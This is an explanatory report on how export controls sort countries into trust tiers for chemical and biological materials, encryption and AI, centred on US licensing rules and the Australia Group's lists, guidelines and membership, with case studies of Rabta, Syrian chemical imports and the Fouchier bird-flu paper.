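# Sorting Countries by Trust: Export Tiers for Biological and Chemical Materials, Cryptography and AI

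## How export controls sort countries

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get their government's permission before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of the controlled items are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. A corrosion-proof pump, for example, can be used in a fertiliser factory or a nerve-gas plant. Evans (2014) recounts in *Revising export control lists* that the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius divided goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. A government can forbid the sale of warships to an enemy and leave the trade in paintings alone. But banning the sale of dual-use goods would badly disrupt ordinary commerce, and selling them freely would arm some buyers, so governments decide who may buy them by sorting the buyers.

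A trust tier is a group of countries, organisations or people that get the same access to a controlled item. Governments have used such tiers for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons since 1985. They also used them for encryption software in the 1990s, and have used them for advanced AI chips and models since 2025. Evans says any control system rests on three assumptions: that officials can define the items, that they know whom to keep them from, and that they can control where the items go. Trust tiers address the second assumption, and they are worth little if the other two fail.

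### From control list to licence

The American rules are a convenient example because the whole procedure is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them as the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Part 732*, which explains the order of steps, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons project.

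The exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories running from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, or chemical and biological weapons. The exporter then looks up those reasons in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with a row for every country and columns for the reasons. An X where row and column meet means the exporter needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given recipient.

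Many sales still do not need an individual licence because they fall under a licence exception, a standing rule that allows certain exports on conditions fixed in advance. One exception covers shipments below a value limit, and another covers certain goods bound for what BIS calls Country Group B, a long list of countries from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. Under *Part 740*, BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice.

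Suppose an American company sells a pump for $10,000, and three customers want to buy it. Like the sample entry in BIS's *Part 738*, the pump's list entry controls it for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, limits the low-value exception to $5,000, and allows the Group B exception.

- The customer in Germany gets it at once. The chart has no X for Germany in either of the relevant columns, and the seller writes "no licence required" on the shipping papers.
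- The customer in Chad gets it too, by a longer route. Chad has an X under national security, so the sale needs a licence or an exception. The price rules out the low-value exception, but Chad is in Group B, and the pump can go without an application if the seller meets that exception's conditions.
- The customer in China has to wait. China has the same X as Chad, but it is outside Group B, and it is also in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a United States arms embargo. The seller must apply, and officials decide.

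Licence requirements depend on the customer as well as the destination country. If the German customer for the pump is on BIS's Entity List, the seller faces extra licence requirements and cannot use most licence exceptions. The list is for parties that BIS reasonably believes are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

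A buyer might avoid these controls by ordering a pump that falls just short of the listed specification. Governments therefore also use a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told by the authorities, that the buyer intends a weapons use. The European Union's version, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and also military use in countries under an arms embargo. Governments disagree about how much an exporter must know before a licence is required. According to a May notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Ireland, Italy and Sweden extend the requirement to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion, while Germany, France and the Netherlands do not. Under the same EU regulation, an Italian pump-maker with grounds to suspect a customer must therefore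 apply for a licence, while a German competitor with the same grounds need not.

The system relies on penalties. According to the website PolicyRisk, the American maximum for a wilful criminal violation is $1 million and 20 years in prison, with civil fines of roughly $377,700 per violation. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from American exports altogether. For a firm that depends on American parts, that may be the worse threat.

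### Four ways of sorting

The pump's journey mixed several ways of deciding whom to trust, and it helps to pull them apart.

Governments can treat a country as trusted if it belongs to an export control group. The online course chapter *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* gives the origins and size of four relevant groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1974, has 48 member governments and covers nuclear material and equipment. The Australia Group includes 42 states and the European Union, and covers chemical and biological weapons and the means of making them. The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 partners and covers missiles, drones and other uncrewed means of delivering such weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 member states and covers conventional arms and related dual-use technology, including encryption.

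A published country list shares most of its names with the clubs, but one government or bloc writes it and can depart from their membership at will. The table in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* has a column for each of the four clubs but omits some members. Russia is missing from the Wassenaar, missile and nuclear columns, and China from the nuclear one, although both belong to those clubs. The European Union departs from the clubs less sharply. Its broadest general authorisation covers most of the EU control list for a few destinations, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea, Argentina and Turkey belong to all four clubs, but Ireland's Department of Enterprise lists them under a narrower authorisation that covers only certain items. Being on such a list makes a country easier to sell to. *Export Dual Use*, from Austria's economy ministry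 (BMWET), describes sales under a general licence as approved in advance for every exporter, who only has to register once.

Some export controls depend on the buyer as well as the country. The Entity List names specific buyers, and other rules restrict exports to military users. BIS applies the military rules to every item under American jurisdiction when the user is in Russia or Belarus, but only to specific listed items when the user is in China, Venezuela or one of a few other countries.

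The remaining method sorts recipients by how they protect the item once they have it. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked that buyers of its most sensitive goods accept full international safeguards, which means letting inspectors account for their nuclear material. A country or company can earn access under this test by changing its behaviour, which a list of friendly countries does not allow. The test also costs more to run because someone has to check that recipients comply.

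Real rules combine these methods, and the United Arab Emirates is an extreme case. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5, its most favoured list, through the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The UAE belongs to none of the four regimes, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). The new status also works differently for the UAE than for most countries in the group. Its main exception applies only when every recipient is a UAE government agency, which excludes government-owned corporations, or a company that BIS has approved by name after weighing its compliance capabilities and track record. Squire Patton Boggs told its clients that a UAE company that BIS has not approved gains nothing from the new status.

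BIS's stated reasons are just as mixed. The agency cites the UAE's system of trade controls, which is relevant evidence. It also cites military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, which have little bearing on whether a sensitive machine will stay where its seller sent it. "Trusted" in these lists often means "allied" or "useful", and it helps to keep these meanings separate even where officials do not.

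### Coordination at home and reach abroad

The four clubs are multilateral regimes, which Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, describes as informal groups whose commitments are politically but not legally binding. Members agree by consensus on common lists and guidelines, and tell one another which licences they have refused. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides each licence application itself. Australia Group members also promise to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused, but no regime can overrule a licence. Because decisions require consensus, one reluctant member can hold up a new entry, and Brockmann reports criticism that growing membership has made agreement harder.

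A unilateral control is one that a single government imposes on its own. In American list entries, a code with 99 as its second and third digits, such as 2B991, marks a unilateral control. Ordinarily a national law stops at the border, and foreign competitors can ignore it. The United States extends its law further through re-export rules, which cover shipments of items under American jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. BIS's *Part 734* puts goods of American origin under that jurisdiction wherever they are. The German customer therefore needs an American licence to sell the pump on to China, even if German officials approve the sale.

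American rules can still apply after the pump is built into another product. If the German firm builds it into a machine worth $50,000, controlled American content might make up 20 per cent of the machine's value. The threshold for most destinations is 25 per cent, so the firm can ship the machine to China free of American rules, but the threshold for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria is 10 per cent, so shipping it there needs American permission. In some cases there is no threshold, and any amount of controlled American content is enough for the rules to apply. The foreign direct product rules also cover certain goods with no American parts, if the maker used particular American technology or software, or a plant that derives from it.

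Both approaches address foreign availability, the extent to which a refused buyer can get an equivalent item elsewhere. If a Swiss company makes an equally good pump, an American refusal mostly moves the order to Switzerland. A regime addresses this by getting the Swiss government to refuse as well. Re-export rules make the Swiss pump subject to American law, which works only as long as the Swiss manufacturer needs something American and cannot easily redesign the pump without it. A control can still be useful when foreign availability is only partial. Evans counts delay and added cost among the aims of export controls, and a refused buyer may have to settle for a worse pump that arrives six months late.

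Knowledge is harder to control than pumps because it can leave a country without any shipment. American law therefore treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Showing someone a drawing or talking them through a process can count as a release.

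The same difficulty is greater with AI models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model, and nobody can cut them off. With API access, customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can end their access at any time. In August 2026, the American regulations still had a separate entry for weights, 4E091, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

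### Three questions for any system of tiers

An export control regime admits members by consensus, so a country's standing in it depends on many governments. BIS acted alone in putting the UAE in its top group, and can remove it the same way.

The measured benefit of trusted status is sometimes small. BIS expects the UAE's promotion to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, and values the saving in paperwork at $950. The larger benefits are speed, certainty and access to goods that might otherwise have been refused. A government will accept obligations in return for a place in the tier only if it values these benefits.

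When a firm in a trusted country sells to a forbidden customer, the US response depends on whether American law covers the sale. If a German firm resells an American pump to such a customer, BIS can punish the firm. If it sells a wholly German pump under a German licence, American law may not apply, in which case the US government can only try to persuade Germany or threaten to move it down a tier. Within an export control regime, the other members can complain and share what they know, but they have no court to take the matter to.

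## The Australia Group: membership, lists and the no-undercut rule

The Australia Group grew out of the Iran–Iraq war. In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used nerve agents and mustard gas, in breach of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through legal trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, adds that chemicals, equipment and materials had come from several Western countries.

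Several governments reacted by requiring licences for exports of certain chemicals, but their rules did not match. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, buyers were soon trying to use the differences to get round the controls. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the countries with controls meet to harmonise them, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The group now meets every year, usually in Paris, with Australia as permanent chair and host of the secretariat. Brockmann thinks this arrangement prevents initiatives from lapsing, as they can when a one-year chair steps down, but leaves nearly all the work to one government.

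At first the members dealt only with chemical weapons and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. In 1989 they put 50 precursors on a "warning list" and suggested that governments control them, and in 1991 they agreed to control exports of all 50 to every destination. They added biological weapons in 1991, and in 2002 they officially extended the group's concern to terrorists as well as states.

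Brockmann counts 17 member states by the end of 1985 and 30 by 1996, when South Korea joined. Most of the later members were European countries, including the states that entered the European Union in 2004. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007, which brings the total to 42 states and the EU. Russia belongs to the other three regimes but not to this one. China, Brazil, Iran and North Korea are also outside it. All 42 member states are parties to the two treaties that ban the weapons themselves, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997.

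### What the five lists cover

Members keep five common control lists: chemical precursors, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The lists go further than the treaties. For example, the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) of precursors includes potassium fluoride, which is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals.

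Equipment entries specify function, size and material. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 litres and have inner surfaces made of a listed corrosion-resistant material, such as a high-nickel alloy or glass. It exempts equipment specially designed for food processing or water purification if the design makes it unsuitable for handling chemical warfare agents.

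The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) covers live cultures of organisms such as *Bacillus anthracis*, the anthrax bacterium. It applies to natural strains, modified strains and those built from scratch in a laboratory. It also includes genes that are specific to a listed virus or could make another organism more dangerous. Licensed vaccines are exempt.

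Both equipment lists also cover technology, meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing blueprints counts as a transfer, and so does training someone. Basic scientific research is exempt, as is information in the public domain, which the members define as material available without restrictions on passing it on. The members therefore do not try to control knowledge once it has been published, however dangerous.

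### Consensus and the guidelines

Like the other regimes, the group decides by consensus. Licensing officials settle most list changes at the Implementation Meeting, usually without needing the annual plenary's approval. Between meetings, members sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a change passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Brockmann rates the group the most consistent of the four regimes at agreeing on list changes, but it can still be slow. Members held a technical discussion of Novichok nerve agents in June 2018 but did not agree to add the precursors until February 2020.

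In June 2002 the members adopted formal licensing guidelines. Under the current text, the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses a sale if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a weapons programme or terrorism, or that the risk of diversion is significant. Officials consider the buyer's record, the credibility of the stated use, the middlemen involved, and the strength of the receiving country's export controls.

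The guidelines apply to every transfer of a listed item, including transfers between members. Each government may decide whether to speed up licences for destinations with "consistently excellent non proliferation credentials", though the guidelines do not set up a trusted group of countries. The group's membership often serves as a trust tier, but only because individual governments have chosen to treat it as one in their own law.

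Before approving a sale, the exporting government should also be satisfied that the buyer will not re-export the item, or that the buyer's own government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. If it is satisfied of neither, it should get assurances that the buyer will ask for the exporting government's consent first. This condition favours buyers in any country that applies the guidelines, whether or not that country is a member.

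### Denial notices and the no-undercut rule

Suppose Germany refuses to license the export of a 50-litre fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, to a research institute outside the group. Germany notifies the other members of the refusal. The institute then orders a similar fermenter from a French company. Under the no-undercut rule, France must consult Germany before licensing the sale, but it does not need Germany's agreement.

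The duty covers only exports that are "essentially identical" to the refused one. For chemicals and biological agents, that means the same substance. For equipment, it means the same or similar specifications and performance. The consignee (the recipient of the goods) must also be the same. The rule is therefore narrower than a pledge about exports to a particular country, which is how the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes it. If a trading company orders the fermenter on the institute's behalf, the French licensing office has no duty to consult Germany, although the order may still look suspicious.

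The guidelines set no fixed number of years for the duty. It ends when the German refusal has expired or Germany has rescinded it.

The no-undercut rule depends on members reporting their refusals. *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group between 1996 and 2001. The intended destinations included China, India and Syria, and 15 of the 27 cases involved precursor chemicals. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report them because officials had refused the licences for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons, but the group's secretariat disagreed. In each of the four export control regimes, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal. Some of those governments may have had nothing to report. Others, including Australia, France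 and Japan, discouraged doubtful applications informally, so there was no refusal to report.

The auditors also found that the Australia Group set no deadline for reporting and that its secretariat sent out notices weekly on paper. Members did not tell one another which licences they had approved, so nobody could easily check whether one member had undercut another. A State Department official told the auditors that the members were "self-policing". In 2006 the members agreed to develop a secure electronic system, which has probably replaced the paper one, but the guidelines still don't require members to report approvals.

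The guidelines also call for a catch-all control for unlisted items. An exporter who knows that an item is intended for weapons must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. GAO noted that in 2002 the Australia Group was the only regime that required its members to have such a rule. But the no-undercut rule does not apply to catch-all refusals. If Germany used its catch-all power to block the sale of a fermenter too small for the list, France could approve the same sale without consulting Germany. The guidelines only encourage members to exchange information about these refusals.

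As in the other regimes, none of this is legally binding, and the group has no charter. Other members might be less willing to share intelligence with a member that ignored the no-undercut rule.

### Joining the group, or adhering to it

The Australia Group's *Membership* page and Brockmann's study set out how a country joins.

1. The country sends the chair a diplomatic note expressing interest.
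2. The members decide whether to consider an application at all, which spares the country the work of a full application if they are not ready.
3. If they agree, the country submits details of its export control law and policy.
4. Members examine the application and put questions to the country, directly or through the chair.
5. Every member must agree to admit it.

An applicant must be a party in good standing to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. It must control every item on the lists, issue licences competently, have penalties and be willing to enforce them, and be able to exchange confidential information, including notices of refusals. It must also make, export or tranship listed items, so a country that only imports them cannot join. Members allow no exceptions to these criteria, but meeting them does not guarantee admission. According to the Arms Control Association,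 each member also considers whether it is willing to share intelligence with the applicant.

Joining the Australia Group can take years. The United States announced its support for India's membership in November 2010, and India joined in January 2018. Pakistan held talks with a delegation from the group in 2013 and is still not a member.

In 2014 the members created a tier below membership. Any country can become a unilateral adherent by notifying the chair that it will follow the guidelines and the control lists. The members do not vote on the declaration or verify that the country keeps to it. Kazakhstan adhered in 2015, and no other country did until Albania in May 2025. Montenegro followed later that year, so there are now three adherents. The Missile Technology Control Regime has four and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six. Chile said in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but by mid-2025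 it had not sent the notification.

Brockmann offers several reasons for the low take-up. Some governments see adherence as second-class membership and do not want to appear to settle for it. Adherence also does not lead on to full membership, because an adherent that meets every criterion still needs the consent of all the members. Some countries believe their controls under the two weapons conventions are already enough. The benefits are also vague. When the group created the tier, it promised adherents a broader range of information from members. In practice, Kazakhstan has received briefings on list changes, invitations to some meetings and offers of help, but the group's website did not describe these benefits in 2025.

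A country can also get much of the practical benefit without declaring adherence. The lists are public, and many governments outside the group have copied them into their own law, often by adopting the EU's combined control list. Singapore and the Philippines have both adopted the Australia Group lists, though neither is a member or an adherent. Their exporters and trading partners already have the familiar rules, and declaring adherence would bring little more while giving up some of their governments' freedom to change those rules. The members are still trying to persuade countries in this position. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that Japan presented its outreach work in the Philippines to the June 2026 plenary.

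### Three shipments under American law

American law illustrates how a country's membership benefits buyers there. The Commerce Country Chart has three columns for chemical and biological (CB) controls, and BIS's *Control Policy* (text of 1 April 2026) explains each column.

- CB Column 1 requires a licence for every destination, including close allies. It applies to two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and to their genetic material and production technology.
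- CB Column 2 requires a licence for every destination except the countries in Country Group A:3, which is the list of Australia Group members. It covers most of what is on the group's lists.
- CB Column 3 requires a licence only for Country Group D:3, the countries that raise chemical and biological weapons concerns. It applies to certain medical products.

An American supplier might have a live anthrax culture, a drum of potassium fluoride and a 50-litre fermenter to sell. The table also includes ricin for comparison. Germany is a member of the Australia Group, Chile is not, and China and Russia are two different kinds of country of concern.

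| Item | Column | Germany | Chile | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax culture | CB 2 | No CB licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, with added national security review | Licence, normally refused |
| Potassium fluoride | CB 2 | No CB licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, with added national security review | Licence, normally refused |
| 50-litre fermenter | CB 2 | No CB licence | Licence, case by case | Licence, with added national security review | Licence, normally refused |
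| Ricin | CB 1 | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case | Licence, with added national security review | Licence, normally refused |

The rows for the culture, the chemical and the fermenter are identical. At this stage American law distinguishes much more finely between buyers than between goods, and an anthrax culture needs no more permission for export to Germany than a fermenter does. The entries cover only the chemical and biological controls, and other rules can still require a licence. For example, BIS's catch-all control would apply even to an export to Germany if the supplier knew that the buyer meant to make chemical or biological weapons.

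For the sale to Chile, officials ask whether the item would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon, and they must refuse if it would. They weigh factors close to those in the group's guidelines: the stated use, the buyer's reliability, Chile's non-proliferation record and its export controls. For China, they apply the same test along with the licensing policy for national security items. For Russia and Belarus, the policy is to deny applications, with a few exceptions such as civil space cooperation.

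Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro are adherents, not members, so like Chile they are outside Group A:3, and shipments to all three would need a licence. Adherence therefore removes no chemical or biological licence requirement under American law, so governments have little commercial reason to declare it.

Full membership also brought fewer benefits until recently. Before December 2023, most listed pathogens and toxins were in Column 1, and an American laboratory needed a licence to send an anthrax culture even to Britain or Canada. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains why the agency moved these pathogens and toxins to Column 2. In 2021 it had approved about 1,000 applications to send them to member countries and denied none. It concluded that such exports were low-risk because every member had an effective export control system and imposed strict biosafety standards.

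The licensing record supports the change but is not conclusive, because exporters who expect a refusal may never apply, so a licence requirement can deter bad orders without producing a denial. But a thousand approvals a year were taking up time that BIS wanted officials to use on riskier destinations. The agency now relies more on the group's admission process, since Germany's membership is the main evidence that a German laboratory can be trusted with anthrax.

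### New machines, software and AI

Scientists can now make some dangerous biological material from digital information, without obtaining a sample of the organism. This weakens a control system designed around shipments of cultures and chemicals. Members set up an advisory body on synthetic biology in 2008, and their main response has been to control the machines that make DNA and RNA. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers automated synthesizers that can make continuous strands longer than 500 bases. It also covers software designed for those machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

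In 2024, members agreed to add peptide synthesizers, which assemble short chains of amino acids, to the group's controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adopts new chembio controls, finalizes automated peptide synthesizers rule* (2024), BIS explained that the machines had become faster and could now make chains of more than 100 amino acids, long enough to raise the risk that someone would use the machines to produce controlled toxins.

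Governments can take a long time to write the group's decisions into their own law. In December 2024, the United States adopted decisions from a February 2023 meeting in Rome, 22 months after they were made, in the same rule that adopted the peptide synthesizer control (BIS, 2024). During such a delay, a buyer could look for a member that had not yet acted. Gaps of this kind led to the Brussels meeting in 1985.

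The members have since revised the lists further. At their July 2025 plenary in Sydney, they agreed to update some entries, add new items and revise several internal policies (Australia Group, 2025). They made more list updates at the Paris plenary in June 2026 (Australia Group, 2026). The chair's public statements did not name the items, but the lists themselves are public. Not all the changes tighten controls, since the March 2026 edition of the pathogen list has one virus fewer.

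The members have so far only discussed AI. After both plenaries the chair reported, in nearly the same words, that participants had discussed emerging technology including AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". Neither equipment list has an entry for AI models. A model that designs proteins or DNA sequences would be covered only if it counted as software for one of the listed machines. Even then, the lists exempt software in the public domain, which would probably include an open-weight model that anyone may download and pass on.

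## What the Australia Group stopped and what it missed

The Australia Group's members keep their export refusals confidential, so the public knows far more about the shipments that got through than about those that were stopped. Any judgment of the group has to allow for that. The failures are still worth studying because courts and parliaments have often established which part of the system failed.

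### Rabta

In January 1989 the United States publicly accused West German companies of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The main contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, whose head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, had accepted a $150 million contract in 1984, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides. He later admitted in court that he had soon realised the plant was for nerve gas, according to TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*.

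*Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990) reconstructs how the network operated. Imhausen ran two projects under the name Pharma 150, one in Libya and the other a real factory on an industrial estate in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong factory gave suppliers an innocent delivery address for goods meant for Libya. Parts came from West Germany, East Germany, Japan and the United States, and Toshiba supplied a power station believing that the Libyans were building a desalination plant. In February 1986 an Antwerp trading company, Cross Link, probably shipped chemicals and building materials to Tripoli on a vessel that had declared Hong Kong as its final destination.

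West Germany already had the strictest plant controls in the Australia Group. Since August 1984 it had required a licence for any chemical plant or component suitable for making poison gas, where the previous rule covered only specially designed equipment. But Imhausen never applied for a licence, and much of what it supplied did not need one. The Bundesregierung (1989), the federal government, reported to parliament that by mid-January customs investigators could show only that Imhausen or linked firms had probably sent engineers to Libya, and had shipped a control unit, know-how and plans to Hong Kong. All of this was legal. The control unit needed no licence even for Libya. Technical documents needed one only for the Eastern bloc, a country tier that officials had drawn for the Cold War. A German engineer who helped build a poison gas plant abroad committed no crime. A paper of the Deutscher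 Bundestag, the federal parliament, records that the maker of a process control system bound for Hong Kong had even obtained an official certificate that the system needed no licence.

Officials also had warnings. West Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in April 1980 that Libya planned to build a poison gas plant with help from East and West German experts, though it thought the plant might turn out to be an ordinary factory. In July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen, the Hong Kong contract and Libya as the real destination. The economics ministry had the licensing office check its files, but they held no applications from Imhausen, and the intelligence service had nothing to add. Customs investigators began a targeted inquiry only in August 1988, after much more specific intelligence arrived. Licensing officials learn about exporters mainly from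 their applications, so they have little to check when a firm never applies.

Belgium's country tiers were part of its problem. According to Zanders, the foreign ministry sorted countries into seven categories and put Libya among four countries whose licences were suspended. That list was secret, and exporters had a simplified version with three categories. Libya shared the last category with most of the developing world, while Hong Kong was in the middle one with Sweden and Switzerland. Strategic chemicals could also pass through Belgium without a permit, and "Destination sea" was a valid entry on the transit papers.

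Belgian officials did not always recognise the chemicals either. In 1986 the press revealed that a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum had sold Iraq 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, in 1983. When a member of the European Parliament asked about the controls on "T.D.G.", the economics minister replied that the letters stood for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the control list. Thiodiglycol had been on the list since June 1984.

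Hippenstiel-Imhausen went on trial in 1990, but prosecutors could charge him only with export violations and tax evasion, and he was sentenced to five years. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reports that in 1991 a court sentenced three of his staff to 10 to 16 months, suspending one of the sentences, and that 12 more cases were pending. Even these convictions were a change, since Zanders found that between 1984 and early 1990 only one firm in any member country had been successfully prosecuted. That firm, a small Dutch trader called Melchemie, had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq and was fined 100,000 guilders.

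The scandal changed German law quickly. The White House (1991) listed the reforms in a report on supplies to Iraq. From February 1990 Germany required licences to export any of the group's 50 precursors to any country. That July it raised the maximum penalty for foreign trade offences from three years to ten. A law of October 1990 set a maximum penalty of 15 years for taking part in producing chemical weapons, and it applied to Germans working abroad. The government also introduced a catch-all control.

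The group moved more slowly. West Germany had proposed in April 1988 that every member control chemical plants, but the members did not agree on an equipment list until 1991, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Australia Group*. Brockmann credits Rabta with significantly strengthening controls. The members were also under pressure from investigations during the Gulf War, which had by then exposed German supplies to Iraq's chemical weapons programme.

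Libya kept buying equipment in Germany despite the new rules. In the early 1990s it began a second, underground plant at Tarhuna. The Bundesregierung's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), an answer to questions from Green members of parliament, reports that a German firm exported tunnelling machinery worth about 3.4 million marks to Libya in 1991 and 1992. Prosecutors closed the case in 1993 because they found no sign that the suspects knew of a link to a weapons plant. In 1996 the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services spoke of illegal attempts by German firms to send plant components to Libya through Belgium.

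When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared far less poison gas than its Rabta plant could reportedly have made. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* cites reports from the early 1990s that Rabta could make 10,000 pounds of agent a day, or about 4.5 tonnes. Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of sulfur mustard, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, which is less than six days' output at that rate. The new government declared more after Gaddafi fell in 2011.

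Export controls may partly explain why Libya's output at Rabta fell short of the plant's estimated capacity. Zanders reports that German intelligence thought in March 1990 that the Libyans were making mustard by makeshift methods in unsuitable equipment, which was corroding badly. One would expect this if Libya could not get the right vessels and people. But the capacity estimate may also have been inflated, and the Libyans may have held back because Washington was hinting at an air strike. Press reports that a fire destroyed the plant in March 1990 were wrong or exaggerated, since Libya asked the OPCW, the body that enforces the convention, in 2004 for permission to put two factories at Rabta to peaceful use.

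### Syria

Libya had to hide what it was buying, but Syria often did not, because several of the exports that later embarrassed member governments were either licensed or did not need a licence at the time.

| Exporter | Period | Chemical | Amount | On the group's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1983–86 | Dimethyl phosphite, trimethyl phosphite, hydrogen fluoride | Several hundred tonnes of each phosphite, less of the fluoride | Group founded in 1985; all three listed by 1990 |
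| Germany | 2002–06 | Hydrogen fluoride and other fluorides | More than 100 tonnes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2004–10 | Sodium fluoride | Five licences | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2012 | Sodium fluoride, potassium fluoride | Two licences, nothing shipped | Yes |
| Belgium | 2014–16 | Isopropanol | 168 tonnes, to Syria and Lebanon | No |

The earliest exports probably did the most harm. In July 2014 William Hague, then the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Syria had likely used chemicals sold to it in the 1980s to make nerve agents, including sarin. The sales happened shortly before and after the Australia Group first met, when national control lists were short and new.

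The licences Britain granted in January 2012 are a better test of the mature system, and they reflect poorly on it. Both chemicals were on the list, the exporter applied, and officials reviewed the application. The stated use, finishing aluminium for windows and showers, was plausible, and Britain approved the sale to Syria ten months into the uprising there. It revoked the licences that July, after the European Union had tightened its sanctions and before the exporter had shipped anything. When the approvals became public in 2013, a few weeks after the sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, members of Parliament's arms export committees criticised the decision to license such chemicals to a country already at war with its own people.

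British ministers replied that they had no evidence of misuse. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because fluorides are used in toothpaste and metal finishing as well as nerve agents, and officials in London have little means of finding out how a shipment is used once it arrives. The group's guidelines do not tell officials how to treat a respectable buyer in a country whose government has a chemical weapons programme. Case-by-case review approved the sale, which a rule that sorted by country would have refused. A sanctions decision unrelated to the Australia Group then stopped it.

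The Belgian case involved isopropanol, which the group does not list. Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant, and also an ingredient of sarin. Syria destroyed its declared stock of about 120 tonnes in 2014 under international supervision. EU sanctions required a licence to sell Syria isopropanol of 95 per cent purity or more. Between 2014 and 2016 three Flemish companies exported 168 tonnes without one. They said they had not known about the requirement and that customs had cleared the goods.

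The sales came to light through public trade statistics, not through a licensing officer. The Belgian magazine *Knack* and the Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, found them there and reported them in April 2018. In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted the companies of exporting without a licence and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The case did not establish that any of the isopropanol reached a weapons plant.

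The group's omission of isopropanol was reasonable, because members could not sensibly require a licence for every drum of a cheap solvent sold anywhere in the world. A sanctions list aimed at one country can include such a chemical with little burden. It complements the group's controls, but it works only if exporters and customs officers know that it exists.

### A licence to publish

Chemicals have to be shipped across a border, but methods for altering a virus can spread through a published paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, and submitted a paper on the work to the journal *Science*. An American advisory board first asked that the details be withheld, then reversed its position in March 2012.

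The EU has copied the Australia Group's controls on highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and on the technology for producing them, so Dutch officials told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export and needed a licence. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

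Erasmus went to court anyway, to establish that no licence had been necessary. It relied on two exemptions, for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both. The EU defines basic research as work not mainly directed at a practical aim, and the judges held that making a virus airborne was a practical aim. They also held that the public domain exemption did not apply, because Fouchier had combined published techniques to get a new result that was not yet public.

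In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the government had been right. It held that Erasmus had no remaining legal interest in the dispute because it already had its licence.

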